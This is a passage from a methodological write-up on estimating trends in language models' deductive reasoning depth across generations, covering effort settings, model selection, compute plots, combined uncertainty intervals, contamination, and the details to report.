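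The effort setting also has to stay comparable across generations. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), a test made of logic puzzles, GPT-5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 solved 6.0%, 7.7% and 9.3% at medium effort. Raising GPT-5.2 from no reasoning to the highest effort multiplied its number of correct answers by 81. These models are superseded and the scores aren't depths, but if a series switched from medium to maximum effort halfway through, most of its apparent growth would come from the switch.

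Extra software around a model can have a similar effect. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) estimates time horizons on math problems that people usually solve by programming. Grok 4 Fast had a horizon of 0.32 hours on its own and 1.73 hours inside an agent program. At the paper's doubling time of 75 days, this difference equals about six months of progress, though the two set-ups also differed in other ways, such as the number of attempts.

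That doubling time comes only from the seven models that set a new record when they were released, spanning 345 days from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.4. Using only the first and last would give 62 days instead of 75, so the estimate is sensitive to individual models. Selecting record-holders makes sense for measuring the frontier, but it favors models that happened to score a little above their true ability. This selection method also stops working on a test with a low depth limit, because no model can visibly beat one that is already above the limit.

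It's best to choose the rule for which models to include before looking at the results. For a frontier trend, the rule could be to include each major developer's strongest public model in each half-year, tested at its highest effort setting and without tools. The tester can then repeat the fit with all models and with record-holders only, and report how much the slope changes.

### Date or compute

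Plotting depth against release date shows how fast it has grown, whatever the cause, while plotting it against training compute shows how much depth developers have gained from larger training runs. If compute quadruples and depth doubles every year, depth grows with the square root of compute. If compute later only doubled each year and this relationship held, depth would take two years to double, and only the plot against compute would help predict the slowdown.

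Many developers don't publish the compute they use, so McGinness and Baumgartner could calculate the compute spent on answering questions only for open-weight models. The number of tokens is a poor substitute for compute. With the plain prompt, DeepSeek-R1 used about nine times as many tokens per question as Llama 3.1 405B but slightly less compute, because only a small part of R1 is active for each token.

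Depth also doesn't grow with compute at the same rate in every model. In the power laws that Huang and colleagues fitted, doubling the lookahead took about 6 times as much compute for Qwen3-0.6B and 21 times as much for Pythia-1.4B. It is therefore more practical to plot the main trend against release date, and to add a second plot against compute for models whose developers disclose it.

### Combining the sources of uncertainty

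A margin of error based only on the number of questions leaves out most of what could be wrong. One way to include the rest is to repeat the whole analysis, say 1,000 times, with small random changes:

1. Draw a new set of questions at each depth, with replacement, and use the same set for every model.
2. Fit the accuracy curves using a shape picked at random from the plausible ones.
3. If some depths come from another test, draw the conversion factor from its interval.
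4. For any model with suspected contamination, lower its depth by an amount drawn from a plausible range.
5. Draw a new set of models, with replacement, and fit the trend.

The middle 95% of the resulting doubling times is the combined interval.

When resampling, a tester has to keep related results together. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's repeated runs of the same model on the same task were all successes or all failures in 83% of cases, whereas independent runs would have agreed in about 60%. Ten attempts at one question therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of ten questions. In ProLong, each program comes with two questions, so a tester should draw both or neither.

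The assumed shape of the accuracy curve also affects the estimates. When Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of task length with a flexible curve, some models' horizons moved outside METR's published 95% intervals. They compared the two shapes by predicting results on groups of related tasks left out of the fit. A tester could do the same with groups of questions that share a template, although this can't show whether the curve holds at greater depths.

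To see which errors matter most, suppose a deeper test has measured the five generations at 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Here is how far each kind of error could move the doubling time from one year:

| Source of uncertainty | Assumed size | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of questions | ±10% on each depth | 0.96–1.05 |
| Linking | First two depths too high or low by a factor of 1.25 | 0.91–1.11 |
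| Contamination | Newest depth up to 50% too high | 1.00–1.13 |
| Scatter of models around the trend | σ = 0.5 | 0.76–1.45 |

Combining the uncertainty from sampling, linking and scatter gives an interval of about 0.75 to 1.5 years, barely wider than the interval from scatter alone. The best way to narrow it is therefore to test more models, and asking more questions would hardly help.

With only five models, though, resampling them works poorly, because about one resample in ten contains just one or two different models. A tester can instead leave out one model at a time and report how the slope changes, or assume a value for σ as in the Tobit example.

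Errors that affect all models equally have little effect on the slope, because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the line up or down without tilting it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the uncertainty in how long METR's tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

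A generous definition of a step would likewise matter little to a depth trend if it raised every model's depth by the same factor. Contamination is more dangerous because it can inflate the newest models' measured depth most. ErnestScribbler points out that METR faces a similar risk because the people timed on harder tasks may have been more skilled, and the published data can't settle whether they were.

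### Published trends in deductive depth

No published study seems to fit reliable deductive depth against release date across more than a few generations on one test. The closest is McGinness and Baumgartner's PrOntoQA study, which covers models from 2023, 2024 and 2025. But its questions stop at three steps, and they reported one score for all depths together. With its best prompt, every model scored at least 95% except GPT-3 and the original Gemini. Both are from the 2023 group, so even with separate scores at each depth, the test could probably measure depth limits only for models from that year.

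Al-Negheimish and colleagues measured much greater depths with ProLong, but their eight models were released within about three months of each other. Models of the same age differed by much more than any growth expected in that time. METR's series, which Kinniment and colleagues updated in November 2026, covers many more generations, but it measures software and research tasks by how long they take people. The Project Euler trend also uses human time and covers less than a year.

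A tester could start filling this gap by running ProLong on older open-weight models. ProLong's questions and generator are public, and its shallow questions are short enough for models with small context limits. For each new model, the tester should generate fresh programs and check whether the model was trained on the generator.

### What to report

Anyone who publishes a depth trend should give enough detail for others to check it and extend it:

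- The depth measure, including which inferences count as one step, the reliability level and the correction for guessing.
- The depth limit of the questions used, confirmed with a solver.
- The number of questions at each depth, the balance of answers, and how many questions share a program or template.
- Which models are censored and how the fit treats them. On the plot, an upward arrow can mark each one as a lower bound.
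- The test conditions for each model: its exact version, prompt, reasoning effort, output limit and tools, and how unfinished answers were scored.
- What each developer has disclosed about training on the test or its generator, whether the generator was public before the model's release, and the results of any contamination checks.
- A prediction for the next generation, published before anyone tests it.

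The prediction needs an interval and a test deep enough to check it. If the measured depths for the five generations are 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the exponential trend predicts 64 for the sixth. With σ = 0.5, the 95% interval runs from 24 to about 170, so the test should go well beyond depth 170. A result below 24 would be evidence against the trend. A result of 55 would fit equally well with the exponential and with the S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 300, which predicts 53.

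In January 2026, Cotra made a forecast of this kind for METR's software horizons at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with an 80% chance of more than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In early March, after the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that the forecast already looked much too conservative. But the interval around the 12-hour estimate was so wide that the true horizon could have been below, inside or above the range forecast for December.
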